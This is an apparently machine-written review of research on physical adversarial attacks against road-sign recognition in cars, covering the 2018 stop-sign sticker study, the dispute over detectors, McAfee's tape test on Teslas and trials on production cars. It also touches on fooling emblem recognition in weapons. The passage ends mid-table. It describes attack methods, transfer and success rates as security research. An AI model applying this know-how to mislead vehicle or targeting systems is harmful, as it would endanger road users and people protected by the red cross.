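# Physical adversarial attacks on the machine recognition of road signs and protective emblems

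## How software reads a sign and how it can be made to misread one

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object or its lighting that makes recognition software misread the object while people still read it correctly. Much of the research concerns road signs, because many cars now have traffic sign recognition, which is software that finds and reads road signs in camera images. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence that 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use it. Such attacks could also work against software built to recognise the protective emblems (the red cross, red crescent and red crystal), which mark people and objects that the law of war protects.

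The definition excludes several related acts. Painting over a stop sign or turning it away from the road hides it from drivers as well as cameras, and is vandalism. Breaking into a car's computer to alter an image after the camera has taken it is digital tampering, which can be done without going near the sign. Aiming a laser into the lens blinds the camera but leaves the sign unchanged. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of automated driving, similarly distinguishes changes to the surroundings from interference with sensors and intrusion into the vehicle's software. Nearly two-thirds of the attacks in the survey changed the surroundings. Such a change can be noticeable, like odd stickers on a stop sign, as long as a driver still reads "stop".

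### From the camera to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera delivers a stream of still images, each a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. The sign's width in that grid is *s* = *fL*/*D*, where *L* is its real width, *D* its distance and *f* the focal length of the lens. The sign appears twice as wide at half the distance, so it covers the fewest pixels when it is far away and the car has the most time to react.

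Each image goes to a detector, a neural network that locates and names the objects in it. (A classifier has the easier job of naming what a cropped image shows.) The detector first produces many overlapping boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A filter then discards boxes with low scores and, where several boxes cover the same spot, keeps the one with the highest score. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence for such detectors, uses a cut-off of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack can therefore succeed by pushing a sign's score below the cut-off, even if the network still picks up traces of the sign. A lower cut-off would recover some of these signs but would also let through more false detections.

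Even when a sign has not been tampered with, a detector can find it in one image and miss it in the next, so a tracker links detections across images. The tracker opens a track after the detector finds an object in several consecutive images, and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists typical settings. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, opens a track after four detections and deletes it after six misses. Autoware, another driving system, uses three and five, and one research design waits for forty misses before deleting a track. Some cars on sale keep a sign in memory for far longer.

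Planning software then decides to stop, and control software applies the brakes. A car braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. At 50 km/h that is about 28 metres at 3.4 m/s², the gentler of two values that Wang, Luo and colleagues used, and about 16 metres at 6 m/s², the harder one. At either rate, a car that first detects the sign at 10 metres cannot stop in time, but one that is already braking when it loses the sign at 10 metres may still stop.

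### Why a network errs on a sign that people can read

The network learns to recognise a stop sign from labelled photographs, without being given a rule that the sign is red, has eight sides and carries a word. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its output matches the labels. Anything in the photographs that helps to predict the label can influence the output, including faint textures that people never notice. Researchers call some of these cues non-robust features because they predict the label well on clean images but become unreliable after small changes. Someone who alters them can change the output while leaving the sign's shape, colour and word as they were.

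Why networks are so vulnerable to these attacks remains an open question. One recent line of work points to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep apart, so that a change aimed at one disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create the vulnerability, and they offer it as a reason why one attack often works on several networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in toy models changing superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they report only the second effect, with adversarial training (training a network on attacked images) reducing superposition.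 *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. On synthetic data, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, so it had fewer features to represent. Gorton and Lewis see no consensus on the mechanism. These experiments are also far removed from road signs in outdoor conditions, and what is known about attacks on signs comes from trials.

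Trials on a computer tend to overstate an attack's success. A printer reproduces fewer colours than a screen, an oblique view compresses the pattern, a distant sign covers too few pixels to hold fine detail, and sun or shade shifts every colour at once. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) measured the overstatement using photographs of 14,651 real road signs. They added patches (bounded regions whose appearance the attacker controls) digitally, but matched each one to the angle and light of its photograph. A simpler test, which pasted one drawing of a sign onto street scenes, overstated the attacks' success by as much as 50 to 60 percentage points. Light mattered more than viewing angle, and omitting the lighting correction raised the measured success by 23 points on one detector and 14 on another. The patches were still digital, though the team had checked the method against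 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch.

Distance has a less regular effect. Wu and colleagues drove a camera towards a real stop sign with a printed patch, starting 20 metres away. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. The undefended detector then failed on 78 per cent of images between 12 and 8 metres, on every image between 8 and 4 metres, and on 46 per cent of images closer than 4 metres. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) had already described this pattern, in which an attack works best at a particular distance and weakens when the camera is nearer or farther away.

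### Signs missed, misread and imagined

A hiding attack makes the software miss a real sign. Missing a stop sign endangers the people in the car and anyone crossing its path, and the car gives no warning because its software has detected nothing. In a misreading, the software finds the sign but gives it the wrong meaning. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a 30 km/h sign that a classifier read as 80 under reflected sunlight, an error that would endanger people walking along the street. An appearing attack makes the software report a sign that is not there. A car that brakes hard for a nonexistent stop sign mainly endangers the traffic behind it.

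With a red cross, the same errors endanger different people. If a weapon's software is meant to spare whatever carries the emblem but misses the cross on an ambulance, the patients and crew bear the risk, and they cannot know that the mark on their roof has failed. Mistaking a red cross for a red crescent is harmless, because both protect, but mistaking it for a shop sign has the same effect as a miss and may be fatal. A false emblem shields something that has no right to protection. That endangers the soldiers who hold their fire and, if they stop trusting the sign, the next real hospital. Someone may also have a military reason to cause this error, which is rarely true of a phantom stop sign.

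### What the attacker knew and what the tester counted

In a white-box test the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters, while in a black-box test the attacker cannot see inside it. One common black-box method is the transfer attack, which the attacker develops on a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the target. Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed were white-box and 9 per cent were black-box; the rest assumed partial knowledge. White-box results help defenders estimate the worst case, but they are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do to a production car, because its maker keeps the software closed.

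Defences also need an even harder test, against an attacker who knows the defence and designs around it. Only three of the eight defence papers in the survey included one. Wu and colleagues tested their defence this way. It generates a new random set of detectors for each image and combines their findings. The attacker knew everything about the defence except the random numbers. In the worst case, the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect, rose from 19.5 to 25.7 per cent. The original attack had reached 73 per cent against the same detector without the defence.

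Percentages like these depend heavily on what is counted. When Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed one attacked stop sign from 45 metres down to 4, the success rate averaged 71.2 per cent over nine distance ranges. In the five farthest ranges, the detector could not find the clean sign either, but these ranges count as almost complete success for the attack and supply most of the average. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. Hingun and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only signs that the detector found before the patch was applied, and measuring the share of those it then missed or misread.

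The number of trials matters as well. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ordinary models read an attacked speed-limit sign correctly in 37.5 per cent of cases, or 6 readings out of 16. Four models each read one sign at four distances, so one more correct answer would have raised the figure by about six percentage points.

An average success rate also does not show when an attack worked. Wang, Xie and colleagues give the example of an attack that always fails in one half of the approach and always works in the other, so it succeeds on 50 per cent of images. If the car keeps every sign it detects, a hiding attack with this pattern never succeeds, while an appearing attack always does.

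### One sign, 108 images

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. A sign that comes into view at 50 metres stays in view for about 3.6 seconds, and a camera that takes 30 images a second records it about 108 times. The software can misread one of these images and still identify the sign correctly.

The early images matter more than the late ones because the car needs room to brake. If gentle braking takes 28 metres, the software must decide within the first 22 metres, which gives it about 47 images. With hard braking, it gets about 73. Slower software that processes 10 images a second gets only 36 over the whole approach.

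Suppose the detector fails at random on half the images. A tracker that waits for six consecutive misses before deleting a track would then have a one in 64 chance of deleting it on any given run of six images. If it waits for forty, the chance for a given run is less than one in a trillion. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) based its conclusion on similar reasoning, arguing that a simple majority vote over recent images should find the sign. But failures cluster at the distances where a pattern works. In the outdoor test by Wu and colleagues, the detector failed on every image between 8 and 4 metres. A car still doing 50 km/h would take about nine images over that distance, enough misses to delete a track under Apollo's setting, though the car should long have been braking by then. Two groups responded to the 2017 paper with physical attacks on detectors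 in 2018, the same year as the best-known experiment with stickers on a stop sign.

Tests of the whole chain came later, and in the first ones the attacks mostly failed. Shen and colleagues ran three stop-sign attacks in a simulator at 10 to 30 miles per hour, in varied light and weather. All three had high success rates on individual images. Two never made the car cross the stop line, and the third did so only at 10 miles per hour, because the tracker had usually picked up the sign before the attack took effect. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested five pairings of attack and detector, which averaged about 45 per cent success per image, and found no violations at 25 to 35 miles per hour. Each pairing had only ten runs per speed, however, and a car that committed a violation in one run in four would still complete ten runs without one about once in 18 attempts. The simulation also dropped detections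 at random within each distance range, which breaks up the long sequences of misses that a tracker is least able to bridge.

In other simulations, attacks have made the car miss its stop. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), weaker detection delayed the automatic braking and the car passed the stop sign. Wu and colleagues tested a more recent attack on a car that begins to stop once it has detected the sign in three images within a short window, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the attack and no defence, its failure rate rose quickly with speed. At 40 km/h it missed the stop in more than half the runs under one lighting setting, and in over a tenth of them even with the weakest version of the patch.

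## The stop sign with stickers, 2018

By 2017, researchers could make a classifier mislabel an image by altering the file, and some had found that the alteration still worked when they printed the image and photographed it with a phone. A road sign is harder to attack because the attacker controls neither the camera nor the background, and distance, angle and light change as a car approaches. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether a change confined to the sign would still work under these conditions. They released the paper in July 2017 and presented it at a computer-vision conference in 2018.

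The researchers built both of the classifiers they attacked, and the tests were white-box. They trained LISA-CNN, a small network, on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of photographs of American road signs. It labelled 91 per cent of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a larger collection, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, but replaced its German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to experiment on. This network scored 95.7 per cent on its test images and 99.4 per cent on 181 of the team's own stop-sign photographs.

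In the best-known version, they put a few black and white stickers, meant to pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. LISA-CNN labelled it a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs, hence the often-quoted figure of 100 per cent. A photograph counted as a success only if the network had read the clean sign correctly from the same position and then gave the stickered sign the specific wrong label the team had chosen. Some of the misreadings were by a narrow margin. In one close, oblique view, the network's confidence was 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for stop.

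A second sticker design produced the chosen error in only 10 of the 15 photographs. GTSRB-CNN classified a sign with a different set of stickers as an 80 km/h limit in 12 of 15. When the team covered the whole sign with a subtly altered printed copy, LISA-CNN misclassified it every time. It classified a similar copy of a right-turn sign as a stop sign in 11 photographs and as another wrong sign in the other four.

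For the moving test, the team fixed a phone to a car, filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph from about 76 metres away, and ran the classifier on every tenth image. LISA-CNN gave the chosen wrong label in 84.8 per cent of these images and GTSRB-CNN in 87.5 per cent. The two usually quoted figures, 100 and 84.8 per cent, are correct, but they describe one sticker design on one small network. They also rest on few images. At a steady 20 mph the approach lasts about eight and a half seconds, so taking every tenth image from a camera that records 30 a second would give about 26 per drive, and somewhat more at lower speeds.

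Nothing in the car reacted to the sign. The team cropped each image by hand, so the classifiers did not have to find it. When the team cropped more loosely and partly at random, the rate of the chosen error fell to 70 per cent on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN, but the networks still misclassified the sign in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively. The team did not test whether drivers would take the stickers for graffiti.

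### The dispute over detectors

The cropping became the main issue in a dispute with four researchers at the University of Illinois. Shortly before the sticker experiment appeared, they had argued that physical attacks would fail on a moving camera. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they printed stop signs with older attack patterns on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, the detector YOLO found 65 per cent of the clean signs and 29 per cent of those with the most effective pattern. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 and 27 per cent. The researchers took this as evidence that distance destroys the effect. But YOLO missed nearly three-quarters of the clean signs at the longer distance, so the test could hardly have shown an effect there.

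In October 2017 the same group ran the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). YOLO examines the whole image in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first picks out promising regions and then labels them. Both found the stop sign in every photograph, and in the videos they found the attacked signs about as well as real ones. The group gave no detection rates because they thought the result was too obvious to need statistics.

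They argued that cropping removes most of the difficulty. Once a sign has been cropped and resized to a standard size, a distant sign looks much like a near one, so a pattern that works on both has not really survived a change of distance. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and because the box is rarely exact, the pattern sits in a different part of it from one image to the next. Each YOLO prediction also uses at least 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for the two classifiers, and includes some of the sign's surroundings. The group saw no particular threat in an attack on a classifier alone, since no car receives images of signs that are already cropped.

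This was a sound criticism, but the group's own test had a gap. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so running YOLO on them could show only whether those stickers transferred to a detector, not whether stickers designed for a detector would work. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

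Two months later, three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), produced that evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They printed three altered stop signs, filmed them from a passing car and ran Faster R-CNN on the images. The detector found two of the signs about as often as an ordinary stop sign nearby. The third was far more heavily altered, and the detector found it in 78 of 209 images (37 per cent), against 151 of 205 (74 per cent) for the ordinary sign, even though the ordinary sign was smaller and so, if anything, harder to find. But in one of the two settings, the detector found the heavily altered sign in 48 of 51 close views. When the researchers confined the changes to a small part of the sign, as stickers do, the attack worked only occasionally.

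They also tried two simple defences that smooth away fine detail before detection. Smoothing restored detection of all ten stop signs in images with faint digital changes. It did almost nothing against the heavily altered printed sign, which the detector found in 78 of the 209 images without smoothing and in 72 or 85 with it, depending on the method. A pattern bold enough to survive printing and distance seems to survive smoothing too.

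The sticker team responded with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which tested stickers and a poster designed to hide a stop sign from the detector YOLO v2. YOLO v2 missed the sign with stickers in 85 per cent of video images indoors and 63.5 per cent outdoors. When the poster covered the whole sign, the detector missed it in 72.5 per cent of images outdoors. The team set the detector's cut-off at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.25, which made the sign harder to hide. The poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed for, in 85.9 per cent of images indoors but only 40.2 per cent outdoors. These results cover distances up to about 9 metres, where a car doing 50 km/h should already be braking, so they don't show whether the attack works at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop. The team listed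 moving vehicles as an open question.

*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) extended the work to YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, with both hiding and appearing attacks. A later test of its false stop sign showed how closely such a pattern can depend on one detector. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) digitally pasted the false sign into 1,000 scenes and ran eight detectors on them. YOLO v3, which the sign was designed to fool, reported a stop sign in 98.6 per cent of the scenes. Faster R-CNN did so in 20.4 per cent, and each of the other six in less than 7 per cent.

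The Illinois group was right that the 2017 stickers did not fool standard detectors, and that testing on cropped signs is no substitute for testing a detector. They wrongly suspected that no pattern would fool a detector from changing distances and angles. Eykholt and colleagues' main finding, that the variation in outdoor images does not by itself protect a network, still holds. Neither group tested a car that acts on what it detects, but other researchers later tried the attack on cars on sale.

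### An unusually easy target

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN became standard targets for new attacks, so any weakness peculiar to them affects much of the later research. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, compared these two networks from the sticker experiment, and another common in this research called CNN-STN, with five general-purpose image classifiers. They trained all eight on both the American and the German collection, and every network labelled at least 96 per cent of the clean test images correctly.

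In a digital test, the team tried to make the networks trained on American signs read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. An inconspicuous alteration made all three standard networks do so, with 80 to 95 per cent confidence. Three of the general-purpose networks made the same error, but with only 31 to 47 per cent confidence. Neither this alteration nor a more visible one worked on the other two, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2.

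The team also tested the three standard networks by printing the altered signs, pinning them to a wall and moving a camera towards them. The results depended heavily on the training images. After training on the American collection, the LISA-CNN design gave the chosen wrong answer in every image of the inconspicuous sign, the GTSRB-CNN design in 52 per cent and CNN-STN in none. After training on the German collection, which is more than seven times as large, the rates were only 1.7 per cent for the LISA-CNN design and 2.7 per cent for the GTSRB-CNN design. More visible alterations raised the rate to 39 per cent for the LISA-CNN design and from zero to 100 per cent for CNN-STN.

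The original experiment therefore achieved its 100 per cent success rate against the easiest target in this comparison, a small network with a small training set. Pavlitska and colleagues used their own attack, so their low rates for GTSRB-CNN do not contradict the 87.5 per cent the earlier team measured. Their evidence that general-purpose networks are safer is weaker than it appears from the printed results, because it rests on a handful of digital images for each network. They also counted only the error the attacker wanted, so a network with a rate of zero may still have misclassified the sign in some other way.

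### Ordinary stickers on eleven networks

Many road signs carry stickers that nobody designed to fool software. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, studied the effect of such stickers in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*. They trained 11 image classifiers on the German collection and added realistic stickers to images of five kinds of sign, adjusting each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to match the photograph. When they placed up to five stickers at random, covering up to a fifth of the sign, the classifiers recognized the signs almost as well as before.

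Stickers lowered accuracy far more when a computer search had picked their positions to cause errors, and positions picked using one network also caused errors in others. Average accuracy across the 11 networks fell to between 30 and 53 per cent, depending on the network used in the search. The team then put stickers on real signs and filmed them from a car over the last 50 metres of the approach. They also applied the original sticker experiment's method to the same kinds of sign. They tested each sign on two or three networks, and the table gives the average share of images that the networks classified correctly.

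| Sign | No stickers | Method of Eykholt and colleagues | Ordinary stickers in chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 98% | 29% | 1% |
| Yield | 100% | 67% | 3% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No entry | 100% | 72% | 5% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 1% | 1% |

The networks classified the stop sign correctly in every image, even with stickers made by the method that had fooled LISA-CNN. Bayzidi and colleagues attribute this to the sign's octagonal shape and its word, which no other sign in the collection shares. Speed limit signs, by contrast, differ from one another only in their digits. The stop sign is the most famous example in the field, but it is a poor guide to how attacks affect other signs, at least on larger networks such as these.

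The team also tested a conspicuous patch, taken from another study, that left the important parts of each sign visible, and the networks still read at least 99 per cent of the images correctly. They concluded that the older sticker method had worked mainly by covering those parts, and that its special pattern mattered little. If so, some of what researchers count as adversarial success is simple obstruction, and it matters whether a driver could still read the sign. The study tested only networks, so it does not show whether drivers could.

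The results are fairly reassuring about accidental damage, though an average over random positions is a poor guide to the rare sticker that lands where it causes a misreading. The team did not test fluorescent stickers, which may look very different in camera images. They suggested adding images of signs with stickers to the training data, but did not try it.

### Alterations meant to look normal

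People who notice an odd sign may report it, so researchers have also tested changes meant to pass for wear, graffiti or ordinary design. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, tested patches that follow the edge of a sign and leave most of its symbol or number visible. On 265 digital images of Chinese signs, the patches' peak success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80 to 92 per cent.

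The team then printed signs with patches designed for one of these classifiers, a version of GTSRB-CNN, and photographed them in daylight from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. That classifier misclassified 78.3 per cent of the photographs, and the three untargeted classifiers misclassified 43 to 52 per cent. All four had classified the clean prints correctly. But the prints were on A4 paper, which is about a third as wide as a 60-centimetre road sign, so a print at 1.5 metres looks as large as a real sign at a little over 4 metres. The attack's success rate fell with distance even between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and a car has to read a sign from much farther away.

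Ji and colleagues call the edge patches stealthy based on formulas that compare the altered image with the original, and they leave tests with people to later work. The formulas are a weak substitute for such tests. On structural similarity, a measure where 1 means identical, the edge patches scored 0.929. An ordinary adversarial patch, the conspicuous kind they were meant to improve on, scored 0.959, presumably because it left most of the image unchanged.

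Ma and colleagues tested an appearing attack, which makes a detector report a sign that isn't there. They used image-generating software to produce pictures that resemble logos or street art, then filmed printed posters of them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. YOLO v5, the detector they designed the pictures to fool, reported the false sign in 83.3 per cent of images overall. The rate for a false stop sign was 85.4 per cent in sunshine, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. For a false 5 km/h limit, it stayed above 96 per cent in all three conditions.

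The pictures also worked far better on other detectors than the false stop sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* did. In sunshine, six detectors that the team had not targeted reported the false stop sign in 64 to 100 per cent of images. YOLO v4 had the lowest figure, reporting the sign in every image taken within 10 metres but in only 17 per cent of those taken beyond 25 metres. DETR reported it in 99 per cent of the outdoor images but only 42 per cent of the digital scenes. Two production cars displayed a false sign in 97 per cent of drives.

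The team showed pictures to 121 people. Of these, 21 per cent said the image contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine sign, and 41 per cent said such an image was likely to appear in daily life. That second figure is well above the 12 to 18 per cent for most earlier false signs, but a majority still found the picture out of place. An older generated picture that included the word "STOP" seemed plausible to 63 per cent, but 68 per cent also took it for a real stop sign, so it deceives drivers as well as software. The participants saw only still images, and drivers passing a sign at speed might notice less.

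Because the pictures resemble ordinary images, defences that search for suspicious patches had trouble separating them from real signs. With one such defence, NAPGuard, the attack still succeeded in 83 per cent of cases, and the detector still found 97 per cent of real signs. Another, NutNet, cut the attack's success to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of real signs, too few for use in a car. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to give more weight to a sign's text. An attacker would then have to include text that people could also read, so the picture would no longer pass for an ordinary image. This training would not help detectors with a red cross, which carries no text.

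## Stickers tested on cars on sale

In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign had made a Tesla read the limit as 85 mph. Its researchers had tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The 2017 sticker experiment had used the experimenters' own networks, whereas the Teslas ran closed software that was already in cars people were driving and could change the car's speed.

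The team began with a webcam and its own classifier. It repeated published attacks on stop signs, then switched to speed limit signs because cars at the time did not brake for stop signs by themselves. The laboratory classifier still read a sign correctly when the researchers covered part of it or added stickers at random, and only stickers designed to mislead it worked. Such stickers also worked on the Tesla, almost at once. The researchers then used fewer and fewer of them to see when the error would stop, but the camera still read 85 when only plain tape was left. This alteration, which made the news, contained no computed pattern, so the production camera was easier to mislead than the laboratory model.

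Whether the tape counts as an adversarial attack depends on how people read the sign. Mobileye replied that the change could fool a human driver too. McAfee's researchers said that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered. However, a person who overlooks the tape may still misread the number, and neither company reported a test with drivers. The car accepted 85 mph as the limit on a 35 mph road, but a driver who misread the sign the same way would probably doubt it.

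Tesla's cruise control could take its target speed from the limit that the camera had read, and in the first version of this function the driver set that speed by tapping a lever twice. When the driver did this after a misreading, the car began to speed up, and the driver braked well before it reached 85 mph. McAfee's statement that it had made the car "autonomously speed up to 85 mph" is therefore wrong. The effect seemed to occur only with the first version of the function. McAfee's account gives no success rate for the tape and lists the individual trials in a separate table.

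McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to make the error, though McAfee called this testing very limited. Teslas built after the carmaker dropped Mobileye in 2016 did not appear to read signs at all, but that changed within months. *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* (Loveday, 2020) describes a British YouTube channel that used home-made signs to change a Model 3's speed limit and create false stopping points. This was forgery and not an adversarial attack, because people would have read the signs the same way, but the car had no effective check on whether a sign belonged there.

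McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. By McAfee's account, both were grateful but had no current plans to fix the existing system, and Mobileye said newer versions dealt with the problem. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* reported that Tesla would not fix that generation of hardware. Tesla did not answer Bloomberg's questions. In Bloomberg's *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, Beene (2020) quoted Mobileye as saying that it had designed the system to assist a driver, and that autonomous cars would check their cameras against other data such as maps. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee group, thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would use the attack before cars drove themselves. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, was more worried, because an attacker needs access only to the car's surroundings,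 not to its computer.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

McAfee had tested one camera system. Before 2025, only two of the main academic papers on printed attacks against sign detectors had included a production car. Each tested a single model, which one of the papers did not identify, and tried each attack on it once. Wang, Xie and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to find out whether the published attacks worked on popular cars in general.

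The team borrowed or rented four car models. The paper names the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson, but one of these five is a decoy to keep the tested cars anonymous. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed limits, and the fourth both. The team therefore had five functions to attack: reading stop signs on two cars and reading a 25 mph limit on three.

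The team chose three hiding attacks, the only ones that had already transferred from one detector to another in physical tests. One came from the work on detectors by Eykholt and colleagues, one from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Jia, Lu and colleagues published in 2022. The team developed each attack on two substitutes, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and then tried the printed results on the cars. With five functions to test, this made 30 combinations of attack, substitute and function.

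The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, between 1 and 4 pm, with a light meter to keep conditions comparable. The car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect an unaltered one, and drove past at 5 mph, the maximum allowed there. The team made three runs for each combination and counted the attack as a failure if the car's display showed the correct sign in time. For a stop sign, this meant before the car passed it. Speed limits could appear as the car passed, because all three cars showed a new limit only when they were about halfway past the sign.

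Every car read every unaltered sign in all three runs. The attacks failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in every run for the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent (six of 90 runs). The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred from one network to another.

Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the car that could read both kinds of sign. The same car still read every attacked speed limit. Each successful attack worked when the team had developed it on one substitute and failed when the team had used the other. The transfer rates reported in the papers did not predict which attacks would succeed. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues worked despite having the lowest rate, 18.9 per cent. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, and had reportedly succeeded on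 a production car, but it failed in all 30 of its runs.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that published stickers rarely fool production cars, yet one popular car failed every time to display an attacked stop sign, and it was more vulnerable to those attacks than most research models had been. They suggest that the car may be vulnerable because its maker made the detector cautious to avoid false alarms, or because cars on sale lag behind the latest research models, but they could not check either explanation without access to the software.

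### A sign remembered for a minute

Because the overall rate was low, the team looked for a feature of the cars that research models lacked. They found that a car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, and they call this spatial memorization.

To test whether a car stored the signs it detected, the researchers parked it, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, then hid the sign and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been. If the car had stored a speed limit, the limit would appear on the car's display at that point. A stored stop sign would stay on the display until the car passed the spot and then disappear.

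Three of the four models remembered the sign in every run, even after a one-second showing and a 60-second wait. The fourth, which could read only stop signs, never did. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for less than three seconds after it disappears from view. The cars' memory cleared when they passed the sign's position, so it seemed to depend on place rather than time. This is sensible for driving, because a sign the car has read still applies if a lorry then blocks it from view.

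The test also helps rule out maps as an explanation for the failed attacks. The signs stood on a car-park roof for one afternoon, so no map could have contained them. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, including all those tested, the team found no mention in manuals or on websites of any source other than the camera.

Memory does not fully explain the results. The only car that missed attacked stop signs was one of the three that stored signs in memory, while the car without such a memory resisted all six attacks. The scoring may have helped the car without memory, because an attack counted as failed if the stop sign appeared on the display, even briefly, before the car reached the sign. But the two cars must also differ in some other way, most likely in their detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues present memory as one possible major factor, and the evidence does not support a stronger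 claim.

### From single images to a whole approach

If a car stores the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect it, while a false sign has to be detected only once.

If an approach contains ten such moments and an attack works at each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it will hide a sign throughout the approach about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). An attack that creates a false sign keeps it off the display only by failing at all ten moments, which would happen once in ten billion approaches. With a probability of 0.5 per moment, hiding succeeds in about one approach in a thousand, while the false sign appears in all but about one in a thousand. Even with a probability of 0.1 per moment, the false sign appears in about 65 per cent of approaches.

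Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that researchers can calculate without a car. They start with the distance *d* at which the detector can find the clean sign, and divide it into *n* ranges. In each range they measure the share of images in which the attack works, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ for hiding and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for a false sign. If a car moves at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to store a sign, it travels *vt* metres while doing so, and the approach contains *m* = *d*/*vt* moments. The estimated success rates over the whole approach are:

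SysHA (hiding) = (*h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*)

SysAA (appearing) = 1 − [(1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ)]^(*m*/*n*)

The exponent *m*/*n* is needed because the ranges researchers measure in are rarely the same length as the moments in which a car stores a sign. If a range contains two such moments, its share counts twice.

A hiding attack can score badly under this measure because of one weak range. An attack that works on 90 per cent of images in five ranges and on 10 per cent in the sixth has an average of 77 per cent. Counting one moment in each range, its estimated success over the approach is only 6 per cent.

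If a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate in every range, the appearing attack succeeds overall at least as often. It has to work at only one moment of the approach, while the hiding attack has to work at every moment. The gap is widest when both attacks have a 50% success rate in every range. It is then 50 percentage points for an approach with two moments and almost 94 points for one with five.

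To apply the measures to stop signs, the team printed the three attacks and tested them outdoors at up to 30 metres. It ran each attack on the network that attack was designed for and on six others. The table compares the average share of images in which the attack hid the sign with the estimate for a whole approach at 25 to 35 mph.

| Hiding attack | Target network: images | Target network: whole approach | Six other networks: images | Six other networks: whole approach |
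|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
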